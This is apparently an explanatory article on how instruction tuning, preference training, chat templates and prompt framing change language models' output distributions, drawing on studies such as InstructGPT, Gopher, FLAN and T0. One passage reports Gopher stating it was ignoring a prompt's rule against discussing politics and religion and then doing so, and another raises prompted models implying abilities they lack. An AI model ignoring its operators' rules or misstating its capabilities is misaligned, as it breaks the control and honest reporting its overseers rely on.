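# How instruction tuning and preference training change the relation between prompts and model outputs

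## What a prompt is to a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and most of their users write prompts as questions or instructions. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines prompting as giving a model an input or cue so that it produces a desired output or performs a task. But in the first and longest phase of training, a model learns only to predict text, not to produce a desired output in this sense. Developers then train it further, which changes how the model responds to a given prompt.

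### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. In *From Tokens to Agents*, Barolo (2026) explains that the usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens based on how often chunks of text occur. The word "strawberry" enters the network as a few numbered tokens rather than ten separate letters, which is why models until recently miscounted its r's.

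For any sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

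The vertical bar means "given". The output distribution is the full set of these values, one for every possible response to one prompt. It is too large to write out, and the individual probabilities are tiny. Even if every token in a 100-token response had a probability of 0.9, the whole response would come up only about once in 38,000 tries. It usually makes more sense to ask how probable a *kind* of response is, or to sample some responses and look at them.

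Sampling means drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran their models mainly at temperatures of 1 and 0. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution as the model computed it. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output.

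Temperature 0 does not guarantee the most probable response overall, because a likely first token can lead to a string of unlikely ones. It also does not guarantee a good response. At that setting, some of the models in the study repeated a single sentence or paragraph without end when generating Czech text.

### The prompt as evidence and as request

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to predict what comes next in a document, given its opening segment. The document may be a book, a news article, a piece of code or a conversation on a web forum. A model that has had only this training is a base model.

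A prompt gives a base model evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. The person typing the prompt may mean it as a request, but that intention affects the output only to the extent that the text makes a helpful reply the likely continuation. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes the output of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as "the distribution over the ways any person could continue that prompt". These people may be writing in quite different situations.

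Take the bare prompt "What causes hiccups?" The probabilities below are invented, and they pretend that only three kinds of continuation exist.

| Continuation | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| An answer ("A sudden contraction of the diaphragm.") | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Another question ("What causes sneezing?") | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A forum reply ("Same here, mine lasted two days!") | 0.25 | 0.05 |

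The base-model column makes sense once one thinks about where such a line turns up. It could head an entry in a reference work, stand in a list of quiz questions, or open a forum thread. A good predictor has to allow for all of these, so its probability for a response is a weighted average:

p(response | prompt) = sum over kinds of document of p(kind | prompt) × p(response | prompt, kind)

The network need not compute this sum explicitly, but accurate predictions would match its result. In the example, the quiz sheet gets half the weight, so another question is the most likely continuation, even though the base model may well be able to produce the correct answer. Adding the heading "Biology quiz" above the line should increase the weight on quiz sheets further, while ruling out quiz sheets would make the answer more likely.

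Real outputs look much like this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, includes a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued it with three more requests for stories. After a question about what a list does in a piece of code, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as in an exam. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point but did not select among the outputs. They also report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time, so the answer was also a likely continuation, which can easily be missed in a single sample.

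Reynolds and McDonell found the same thing with translation. When they gave GPT-3 the words "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, its most common failure was to write another French sentence. They report that adding a line break after the French sentence makes an English translation more likely, as does putting the sentence in quotation marks. Both changes make it less plausible that the French passage continues, though neither makes the request clearer to a human reader.

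Researchers who want continuations exploit this. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses base models to simulate people in online discussions. The prompt gives the title and earlier posts of a Reddit thread, ends right after the next speaker's name, and contains no instruction.

### What training does to the distribution

Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant in stages, and the standard order runs as follows.

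1. Pretraining applies next-token prediction to an enormous body of text. Dolma, an openly published corpus that Barolo describes, holds three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl's archive of web pages.
2. Instruction tuning keeps the same prediction task but changes the material to pairs of requests and desired responses, usually laid out in a chat template (fixed markers that label who is speaking).
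3. Preference training starts from judgements of which response to a prompt is better, and makes responses like the preferred ones more probable and responses like the rejected ones less so.

A tuned model is one that has gone through instruction tuning, preference training or both. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) says the main difference is that instruction tuning adjusts the prediction of each next token, while preference training works on whole responses and also uses negative examples. Current recipes often have more stages than the standard outline. Lambert adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. The recipe in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) starts with supervised training on long reasoning traces, then uses instruction tuning without them, and ends with direct preference optimization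 (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate model to score responses.

Lambert shows the effect with one unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. This is one sample from each model, so it doesn't show how often either responds this way. Both samples give the right name first and differ mostly in what follows and when the text ends.

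Tuning can also make it harder to get a model to continue a text. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of existing texts to have them continue in the same style. Base models did so, but tuned models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, answering questions in it, summarizing it or rating it, even though the prompt contained no request. The researchers had to add an explicit instruction to continue.

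Two quantities describe such changes more exactly. The first, entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average surprise of an outcome, where surprise is log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. An outcome with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of a quarter has 2 bits. In the invented example, the base model's entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A model certain to produce one kind of continuation would have an entropy of zero.

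KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution has moved from another. To compare a tuned model with its base model, take each response, find the logarithm of its tuned probability divided by its base probability, and average over the responses *as the tuned model produces them*:

KL(tuned ‖ base) = sum over responses of p_tuned × log₂(p_tuned / p_base)

For the hiccups table, this is about 1.4 bits, averaged over the tuned model's responses. Averaging over the base model's responses instead would give about 1.8 bits. Identical distributions give zero. Preference training commonly includes a penalty on the tuned-to-base version, with a weight β, to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of responses that the learned scoring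 system scores accurately. They drop the penalty where a fixed rule checks the answers.

Discussions of "what the model says" tend to merge the question of which response is most likely with the question of how spread out the responses are. These measures make the two easier to separate. In the table, tuning changes the most likely response from another question to an answer, and it lowers the entropy from 1.5 bits to about 0.6. These need not change together. A model that gave an answer with probability 0.4 and each of the two alternatives with probability 0.3 would have the same most likely response as the tuned model but far more spread. The result also depends on how one sorts responses. The 0.90 for "an answer" could cover a thousand different wordings or one wording repeated, and the three-row table does not show which.

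*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives a small example of how the top response and the spread move when the prompt changes. It compares the probabilities that models gave to paired sentences designed to reveal social bias, where an even split has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. The main InstructGPT model showed about as much bias as GPT-3. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, the InstructGPT model's entropy fell, which on this measure means more bias. An instruction can evidently make a model's distribution more lopsided without moving it in the direction the instruction's writer intended.

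### Instruction data in recent base models

The natural way to find out what tuning does is to compare a tuned model with its base model. This comparison is often flawed for recent models because the base model has already been trained on instruction data.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents this in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data. After the main pretraining run, Olmo 3 Base goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion selected tokens. Of these, 1.1% come from the instruction data of the earlier Tülu 3 model and 5.0% from Flan, an older instruction collection, together some 16 million documents. Reasoning traces generated by other models make up roughly another 8%. The developers included this material to prepare the model for later tuning, but it also raised the model's scores before any tuning. With the total amount of text held constant, the mix with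 instruction data and reasoning traces averaged 50.7 on their test suite for base models, against 48.8 without. Other developers presumably have the same incentive to include such material, but few publish their data.

The team kept chat templates out of the final midtraining data, which uses blank lines to separate request from response. When the data contained the templates' special markers, the model produced them in its outputs, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02.

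*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, produces gibberish when the prompt contains chat-template markers, and infers that the chat format comes from later training. That inference is fair for the markers, but the base model's training data may still have included requests and responses in plain text, as Olmo 3 Base's data did by the millions.

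Behaviour gives less direct evidence. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and had another model judge whether each output tried to answer. The Qwen2.5 models tried every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often, and the researchers call it a "nearly pure" base model. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 with the bare question and 23.8 when four worked examples preceded it, although worked examples are a standard aid for base models. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained on questions joined directly to their answers. Mathematics questions also often precede solutions on the web, but that alone does not easily explain why Qwen2.5 stood out, since every model got the same questions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise reports that the Qwen2.5 models follow instructions well "even as base models".

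A base model's training data may include text written by other language models, even if its developer adds no instruction data. Milička and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. They therefore give special weight to davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, which they compare to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic testing contaminated the supply.

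Comparing a base model with its tuned version measures only what the later training stages added, which may be much less than the total effect of instruction data. If a base model already answers every bare question, tuning will appear to have no effect on whether it answers, even if the model learned to do so from instruction data in midtraining. A small difference between a recent base model and its tuned version is therefore weak evidence that instruction data does little, unless the developers have published what the base model was trained on.

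## How the frame around a question changes the answer

A question by itself did little to determine what Gopher, a base model that DeepMind presented in 2021, would write. When its developers entered "What am I thinking?" alone, they got three different kinds of text in three samples: a first-person story that opens in bed at 12:37 on a Friday night, something like a blog post about films to see after the Golden Globes, and a string of further questions such as "Where am I headed?" When the developers put the opening of a conversation before their questions, Gopher began to answer them, even though its weights, the numbers set during training, had not changed.

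A request's frame is the surrounding text that shows what kind of document or exchange the request belongs to. For a base model, the frame can be as short as two labels or as long as several thousand words of invented dialogue. Tuned models also have a frame, although most of their users never see it.

### Labels and worked examples

The lightest common frame puts "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it. In terms of the weighted average over kinds of document, the second label first changes which documents remain plausible:

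p(kind | question, label) is proportional to p(kind | question) × p(label | question, kind)

In the hiccups example, the invented weights were 0.25 for reference works, 0.5 for quiz sheets and 0.25 for forum threads. Suppose the word "Answer:" directly follows a question in 20% of reference works, 5% of quiz sheets and 0.1% of forum threads. Multiplying each weight by its percentage and rescaling gives 0.66, 0.33 and 0.003, so a forum thread is now very unlikely. The label also changes what each kind of document is likely to contain next. In a quiz sheet, "Answer:" is usually followed by the answer, but a worksheet for pupils may have a blank line and then move on, and a good predictor has to allow for that.

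Worked examples can show a model how long and how careful an answer should be, which labels alone do not, because the model can continue the pattern of the earlier answers. This kind of prompting goes back to GPT-3, but *In-Context Alignment* (2023) applies it to open-ended chat with the base version of Llama 2. For each new question, a search model picks the most similar of 9,716 stored prompts, each with a response by GPT-3.5-turbo. In the prompt given to Llama 2, each stored prompt follows the label "Question:" and its response follows the words "Here's an example answer:". The prompt ends with the new question and those same words. The examples may take up 3,000 tokens, which leaves 1,000 for the response. Because the examples are on related topics, they can supply facts as well as a format, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the frame alone.

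Worked examples can also make answers worse, as the drop in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores showed. A frame helps only if it makes good answers more likely than the bare question does.

### A written dialogue

Gopher's developers used a prompt that described Gopher's role, told it to be respectful, and began a conversation between Gopher and an invented user. Given this prompt, the model discussed cell biology over many turns and produced a correct link to a Wikipedia page. It also wrote that single-celled organisms are called prokaryotes, although some are not. In another conversation, it gave the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 instead of 0 and wrote that it had no uncertainty about its answers. The prompt led the model to answer in the manner of a well-informed assistant but could not add information the model lacked, so right and wrong answers had much the same tone.

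The developers also trained a copy of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue selected from the web. Both the copy and the original were given the dialogue prompt, and in 1,400 ratings people preferred the copy exactly half the time. The result shows only that this training added nothing the raters noticed once the prompt was there, not that a prompt can replace training. Web dialogue is also quite different from the demonstrations of good answers that later developers paid people to write.

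Rules in a prompt had a weaker effect. Gopher sometimes wrote, in brackets, that it was ignoring the request not to discuss politics and religion, and then discussed them. Deliberately provocative questions led it to produce insults and discriminatory jokes. This makes sense for a text predictor because many documents state a rule and then show someone breaking it.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied the same technique at Anthropic in more detail in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt consists of fourteen invented conversations, totalling 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before any of the tests existed. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, which the researchers attributed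 to the personality the prompt suggests. In the terms used here, the conversations are evidence about a character, and a model that has read a lot about polite, careful people can infer how such a character would act in situations the prompt doesn't cover.

The prompt's effect depended on model size, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the weights in the network) in tests by Askell and colleagues. The prompt helped models give the better response the higher score in a test of about 200 pairs, and larger models did better with it. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text, and the prompt appeared to reverse this trend. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse but improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Several thousand words of unrelated conversation seem to disrupt the output of small models, while large models seem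 able to pick out what is relevant.

The length of the dialogue in the prompt mattered too. Paid raters who chatted with the models preferred the version with fourteen sample conversations to one with a single conversation. The experiment did not include an unprompted model, because one would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of its turn.

The researchers did not expect prompting to be enough. They worried that a prompted model would imitate the honest people in its training text, for instance by implying that it could book a flight, instead of being accurate about what it can do. The model was also sensitive to formatting, a more basic weakness. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, small formatting changes affected scores far more than the prompt did, and the prompt did not narrow the gap between formats.

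### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

A 4,600-word prompt probably takes up around 6,000 of the 8,192 tokens that the models in this study could read at a time. Training the model on the fourteen conversations could replace including them in the prompt, but training on a text and prompting with it have different effects. Askell and colleagues showed this with a list of numbers. After reading the numbers from 1 to 63, a model gives a very high probability to 64. Training on that list instead teaches the model that such lists are common. It then picks up the pattern once a new list begins, but does not give 64 a high probability straight away.

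Their alternative, context distillation, trains the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. It minimizes this quantity:

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the fixed prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model, and p_θ is the copy in training, with weights θ. The original model receives each passage after the fourteen conversations, while the copy receives the passage alone. Training adjusts the copy's weights until its probabilities for the text match the original's. If the conversations raise the probability of an answer to the hiccups question from 0.25 to 0.9, the copy should give an answer a probability of 0.9 after the question alone. The average is over what the prompted model would write, so the loss is large when the copy gives a low probability to text that the prompted model gives a high probability.

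The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, including toxicity. Raters preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence of a small loss from distillation. Distillation beat plain training on the conversations, but adding a short prompt after either kind of training removed much of that advantage.

Context distillation shows that the line between framing and training is not very sharp, since it can copy the output distribution that a frame produces into the model's weights. Without further training, a frame can get a large base model to answer, stay in a role and keep a certain tone, because the model can already produce text of that sort. The frame adds no knowledge beyond what it contains, and it gives only loose control over the model's behavior when a user pushes against it. Lambert credits instruction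 tuning with making models respond reliably in a question-and-answer format, and lack of reliability was the clearest weakness of the dialogue prompts.

### The chat template

The dialogues in these prompts used ordinary words to mark who was speaking. In the Anthropic study, the software ended the assistant's turn when the model produced the string "Human:". A base model can follow such labels without further training because it has seen many plays, interviews and transcripts. But the same string can appear inside a message. If a user asks for a film script in which a robot talks to a character labelled "Human:", the software will cut the script off at that character's first line.

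Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, say they chose a different format for Alibaba's Qwen chat models because of this ambiguity. The format, OpenAI's ChatML, marks the turns with special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that do not occur in the pretraining text, so the model cannot mistake them for part of a message. If the system message, which sets up the conversation, is "You are a helpful assistant." and the user types "Hello!", the model receives the following sequence.

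1. A start marker, which is one special token.
2. The word "system" and a line break, as ordinary tokens.
3. The text of the system message.
4. An end marker, also one special token, and a line break.
5. Another start marker, the word "user", a line break, the text "Hello!", an end marker and a line break.
6. A third start marker, the word "assistant" and a line break.

The input ends there, and the model's first token is the first token of the reply. The software stops when the model produces an end marker. So when a user types one word, the model receives a prompt of about twenty tokens, nearly all of which indicate what kind of exchange this is and whose turn comes next.

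During instruction tuning, Bai and colleagues update the weights using only the model's prediction errors on the assistant's text, not those on the system and user text. The model is therefore trained to write one character's lines, always after the same markers.

Unlike ordinary labels, special tokens are unambiguous but mean nothing until training gives them a meaning. This is presumably why a small Qwen base model produced gibberish when its prompt contained them. Turning on a template can also add information as well as markers. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) lists the full prompts for several tuned models, and the one for Qwen2.5 states that the model is Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud.

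### Separating the weights from the format

Comparing a base model given plain text with a tuned model given its chat template changes both the weights and the format. Running both models in both formats separates the two effects. Comparing the models in the same format measures what training changed, while comparing formats on the same model measures what the format triggers.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) applied this design to how models talk about themselves. The study used eight pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, for example by describing what happens computationally as it generates the response. Each model answered each prompt ten times. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether each response contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an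 AI" and whether it claimed experience, as in "I feel".

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 12% disclaimers, 5.5% claims of experience | not run |
| Tuned weights | 36% disclaimers, 15% claims of experience | 53% disclaimers, 1% claims of experience |

Tuning raises the rate of disclaimers by 24 percentage points when the prompt is plain text, and adding the chat template raises it by another 17. All eight tuned models disclaimed more and claimed experience less with the template than without it.

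In plain text, tuned models claimed to have experiences almost three times as often as base models, but with the template they hardly ever did. A researcher who compared only the two usual set-ups, base with plain text and tuned with the template, would see a fall from 5.5% to 1% and might wrongly conclude that tuning trains such claims out of the weights. When Gemma 2 9B was asked with the template what it feels like to be itself, it replied that it has no feelings. Without the template, it wrote about "a ceaseless river of data".

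For less direct prompts, the template seemed to matter more than the weights. One set included a request to explain oneself to aliens who have no concept of software or humans. Responses were scored from 0 to 2 for how much they referred to the model. On this set, base models scored 0.37, tuned models in plain text 0.61, and tuned models with the template 1.58. The template supplies most of the information that an AI is speaking when the question doesn't make this clear. On ordinary factual questions, all three scores were close to zero.

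Maczan did not test base models with the template, so the 17-point increase in disclaimers can't show whether the template's effect depends on tuning. If base models also disclaimed 17 points more often with the template, the effect would not depend on tuning. The word "assistant" might be enough to produce it, given how many chatbot transcripts are now on the web. If base models with the template disclaimed 12% of the time, the template would work only because tuning had given it a meaning. This condition is hard to test because markers that a base model has never seen can break its output, but ordinary labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" could replace them if the tuned models received them too.

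Some models in the base row may have seen instruction data during pretraining. Bai and colleagues report putting such data into the pretraining of the first Qwen models, and three of the eight pairs come from a later Qwen generation. The 24 points may therefore understate the effect of instruction data. Some templates, such as Qwen2.5's, also add a system message that tells the model what it is. For these templates, the three conditions cannot separate the effect of that message from the effect of the markers.

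Maczan took three of the tuned models and computed the average difference in internal activity between responses with disclaimers and responses without. He then added this difference at a middle layer while the model wrote its response in plain text. Disclaimers rose from 33% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 75% in Gemma 2 9B, almost exactly the rates that the template produces. In Qwen2.5 7B they rose from 28% to 50%, above the 40% it reaches with the template. The tuned weights can therefore produce the disclaimers, and the template is one way to elicit them. The experiment does not show how the template does this. In Qwen, a random change of the same size also had a large effect, lowering disclaimers by 25 percentage points, and Maczan has no explanation for this.

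The models are small, each category had only ten handwritten prompts, and one judge model scored all the responses, though its scores agreed well with a human's on 87 of them. The exact percentages would probably change with other prompts, but the direction of the template's effect is more certain because it was the same in all eight models. Maczan cites two earlier studies that switched templates on and off for other questions, including one on whether tuned models describe how people behave or how they ought to.

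### Variety with and without the template

Yun and colleagues measured how the template affects something else, the variety of a model's answers. They gave five tuned models nine tasks, both with the full chat template and with just the instruction. For six tasks, each model gave ten responses to each of 512 prompts. Another model turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the average distance between the lists for the same prompt. For the other three tasks, each model responded 1,024 times to a single request, such as to recommend a book, and the score is the entropy of the titles, destinations or news topics in the responses.

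The table gives scores for three of the tasks, first with the template and then with the bare instruction. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Tuned model | Sentence from given words | Story completion (ROCStory) | Book recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.38 | 1.49 → 4.03 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.39 → 0.56 | 4.45 → 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.37 | 4.30 → 4.09 |
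| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 2.29 → 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 → 0.29 | 0.26 → 0.37 | 2.61 → 4.34 |

In 41 of the 45 comparisons, the bare instruction gave more variety. The four exceptions are Llama's sentences from given words, Tulu's travel recommendations, and Qwen's news topics and book recommendations. The difference is clearest in story completion and smallest when the model has to build a sentence from words such as "hay", "eat" and "horse", perhaps because that task leaves little room for variety in any format. The last column contains values above 1, which the paper's definition doesn't allow, so the researchers must have computed them in some other way. Those values are useful only for comparing the two formats.

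To find out which part of the template matters, Yun and colleagues tried two intermediate formats on three of the models and three of the tasks. One kept the template's layout but replaced its markers with meaningless ones. This increased variety only modestly. The other dropped the markers and kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". This allowed more variety than the full template but clearly less than the bare instruction. The models apparently associated their usual answers with the general form of a dialogue, not only with the exact tokens from training.

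A higher sampling temperature increased variety in both formats, but less with the template. Asking for variety did not reliably increase it. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a request for diversity inside the template raised the score for news topics from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the 1.68 measured with the bare instruction, but lowered the score for book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

More variety is not necessarily an improvement. A tuned model that gets a bare instruction may drift off the task, and the distance measure counts off-task responses as variety. Yun and colleagues had a scoring model pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 805 general questions, and the template beat the bare instruction at every number of responses. Some of the variety lost with the template may therefore have come from mistakes. The template is also not the only cause of narrowing. With templates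 on, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version from before preference training, gave the most varied answers of the five models on every task.

### Tasks that need the training format

All five models had learned their behaviour inside a template, so a bare instruction was an unfamiliar format. To test how much this matters, Yun and colleagues tuned two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on the same data, one with the template and one with plain text. The scores below are percentages.

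| Test | Base model | Tuned and tested with template | Tuned with template, tested without | Tuned and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 | 43.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 | 31.4 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 12.8 |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| WSC273 (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
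| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 51.0 |

On mathematics and exact instructions, the model tuned with a template lost its entire gain from tuning when tested without the template, and scored slightly below the base model. The five worked examples in the mathematics prompts did not make up for the missing template. The markers themselves are not necessary, since the model tuned without a template did at least as well in plain text as the other model did with its template. Performance on these tasks seems to depend on using the same format in training and in use.

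One result fits this account poorly. Scores on these two tests were highest, at 43.9 and 53.4, when the researchers picked a template at random from a pool for each prompt. This is hard to interpret because they used only one small model and didn't repeat the training runs.

On code, by contrast, the template lowered the score. A HumanEval prompt is the beginning of a Python function, and a base model can finish it by continuing the text. Inside a template, the same text becomes a message to reply to, and a reply that opens with an explanation can fail an automatic test even if the code is right. Something similar may have happened on WebQuestions, where the prompt already has "Question:" and "Answer:" labels and only an exact match with a reference answer counts. The paper describes this test as barely sensitive to format, but the score fell from 8.9 to 3.5 with the template. MMLU scores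 were nearly the same with or without it.

A tuned model without its template can behave much like its base model on one task and quite differently on another, as with the claims of experience. Unless researchers vary the format, they cannot separate its effect from that of the model's weights. Outsiders usually cannot vary the format on commercial chat systems, because the developer's software adds the template before the text reaches the model.

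## What instruction tuning teaches a model to do with a prompt

Instruction tuning can work with as few as a thousand pairs of requests and responses, yet a tuned model still answers requests that resemble none of those pairs. It may have learned to carry out instructions, or something simpler that gives the same result on most requests.

### One training pair

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write the loss for k training pairs as follows:

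loss(θ) = −(1/k) × sum over pairs of log p_θ(response | instruction)

The probability of a response given an instruction is a product over the response's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per response token. The response is conditioned on the instruction, but the instruction's own tokens usually add nothing to the loss, though Hewitt and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which training on those tokens as well gave better results.

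Suppose one pair consists of "What causes hiccups?" and "A sudden contraction of the diaphragm." The base probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token to predict | Base model's probability | Contribution to the loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| sudden | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| contraction | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| of | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| diaphragm | 0.90 | 0.2 |
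| . | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| End marker | 0.05 | 4.3 |

The network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. At each position, training raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability. At the first position, "A" gets an upward push of 0.95, and "What" (the start of another quiz question) gets a downward push of 0.4 if its probability is 0.4. At "diaphragm" the upward push is only 0.1, because the word already has a probability of 0.9 once the sentence is under way. About two thirds of the loss in this example comes from starting to answer and from stopping afterwards.

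Training changes these scores only indirectly, by changing the weights, which also compute the probabilities for every other prompt. Lambert describes instruction tuning as training the next-token prediction for cases where the preceding text is close to the examples, and what counts as close depends on how the network represents text. If it represents questions about hiccups and questions about tides in a similar way, a change that makes an answer more likely after one will do the same after the other. Pairs on a thousand subjects all train the model to begin an answer and end it, but the particular words they train it to produce differ. This would explain why the habit of answering spreads so far, although it leaves open whether anything more than a habit spreads with it.

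### What counts as following an instruction

In their survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) separate the input of a task, such as a product review, from the template that specifies what to do with it. With the two separated, instruction following can be defined as the extent to which a model's response changes as it should when the instruction changes and the input stays the same. Given the same French paragraph, for example, a model should translate it, summarize it or count its sentences, depending on the instruction.

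A model can do well on many tests without meeting this definition. It may produce text in the right format whatever the instruction was, such as a fluent paragraph that opens like an answer and stops at a suitable point. It may also guess the task from the input. A model that turns every French paragraph into English gets full marks on a French-to-English translation test, and only a different instruction, such as a request to count the sentences, would reveal that the instruction has no effect. Most test sets pair each input with one instruction, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is following the instruction or doing one of these other things.

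### FLAN and T0

Two projects from 2021 tested whether instruction tuning generalizes to new kinds of tasks. Unlike InstructGPT, they did not add preference training, so their results reflect instruction tuning alone.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) converted 62 existing datasets into instructions and responses, with ten templates for each dataset. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and, to test a cluster, tuned a model on the other clusters only. For the test on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also removed the paraphrase datasets because they are so similar. The tuned model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters. Without worked examples, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when they used whichever FLAN template did best on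 separate development data.

The comparison with FLAN's own base model shows more clearly what tuning added. The FLAN scores in the table are averages over templates. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Held-out test | Base model, no examples | Base model, worked examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
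| English to French (BLEU) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| Sentiment of a review (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

In translation and sentiment, the base model matches or nearly matches FLAN when given up to five worked examples. It evidently had these abilities already, and tuning taught it to use them when instructed. On paraphrases and story endings, FLAN stays ahead even when the base model has examples. The base model also received GPT-3's prompts, because Wei and colleagues considered it unsuited to plain instructions, so the columns differ in both weights and prompt wording.

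Instruction tuning helped little on tests already written as text to complete. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference. An instruction adds nothing to such tests because the task is to continue the text.

The other project, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), produced T0, which has 11 billion parameters. The researchers held out four kinds of task at once and trained a single model on the rest. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, despite being about a sixteenth of its size. One of the two exceptions was HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. When the researchers removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, which fits the pattern in FLAN.

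Whether instruction tuning helps a model does not depend on size alone. Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of five sizes. Tuning helped the two largest, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse on held-out tasks. They suggest that the training tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity. But tuning improved T0 at 11 billion parameters, and also at 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues point to T0's different architecture, its pretraining, in which it first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, and their more varied prompts.

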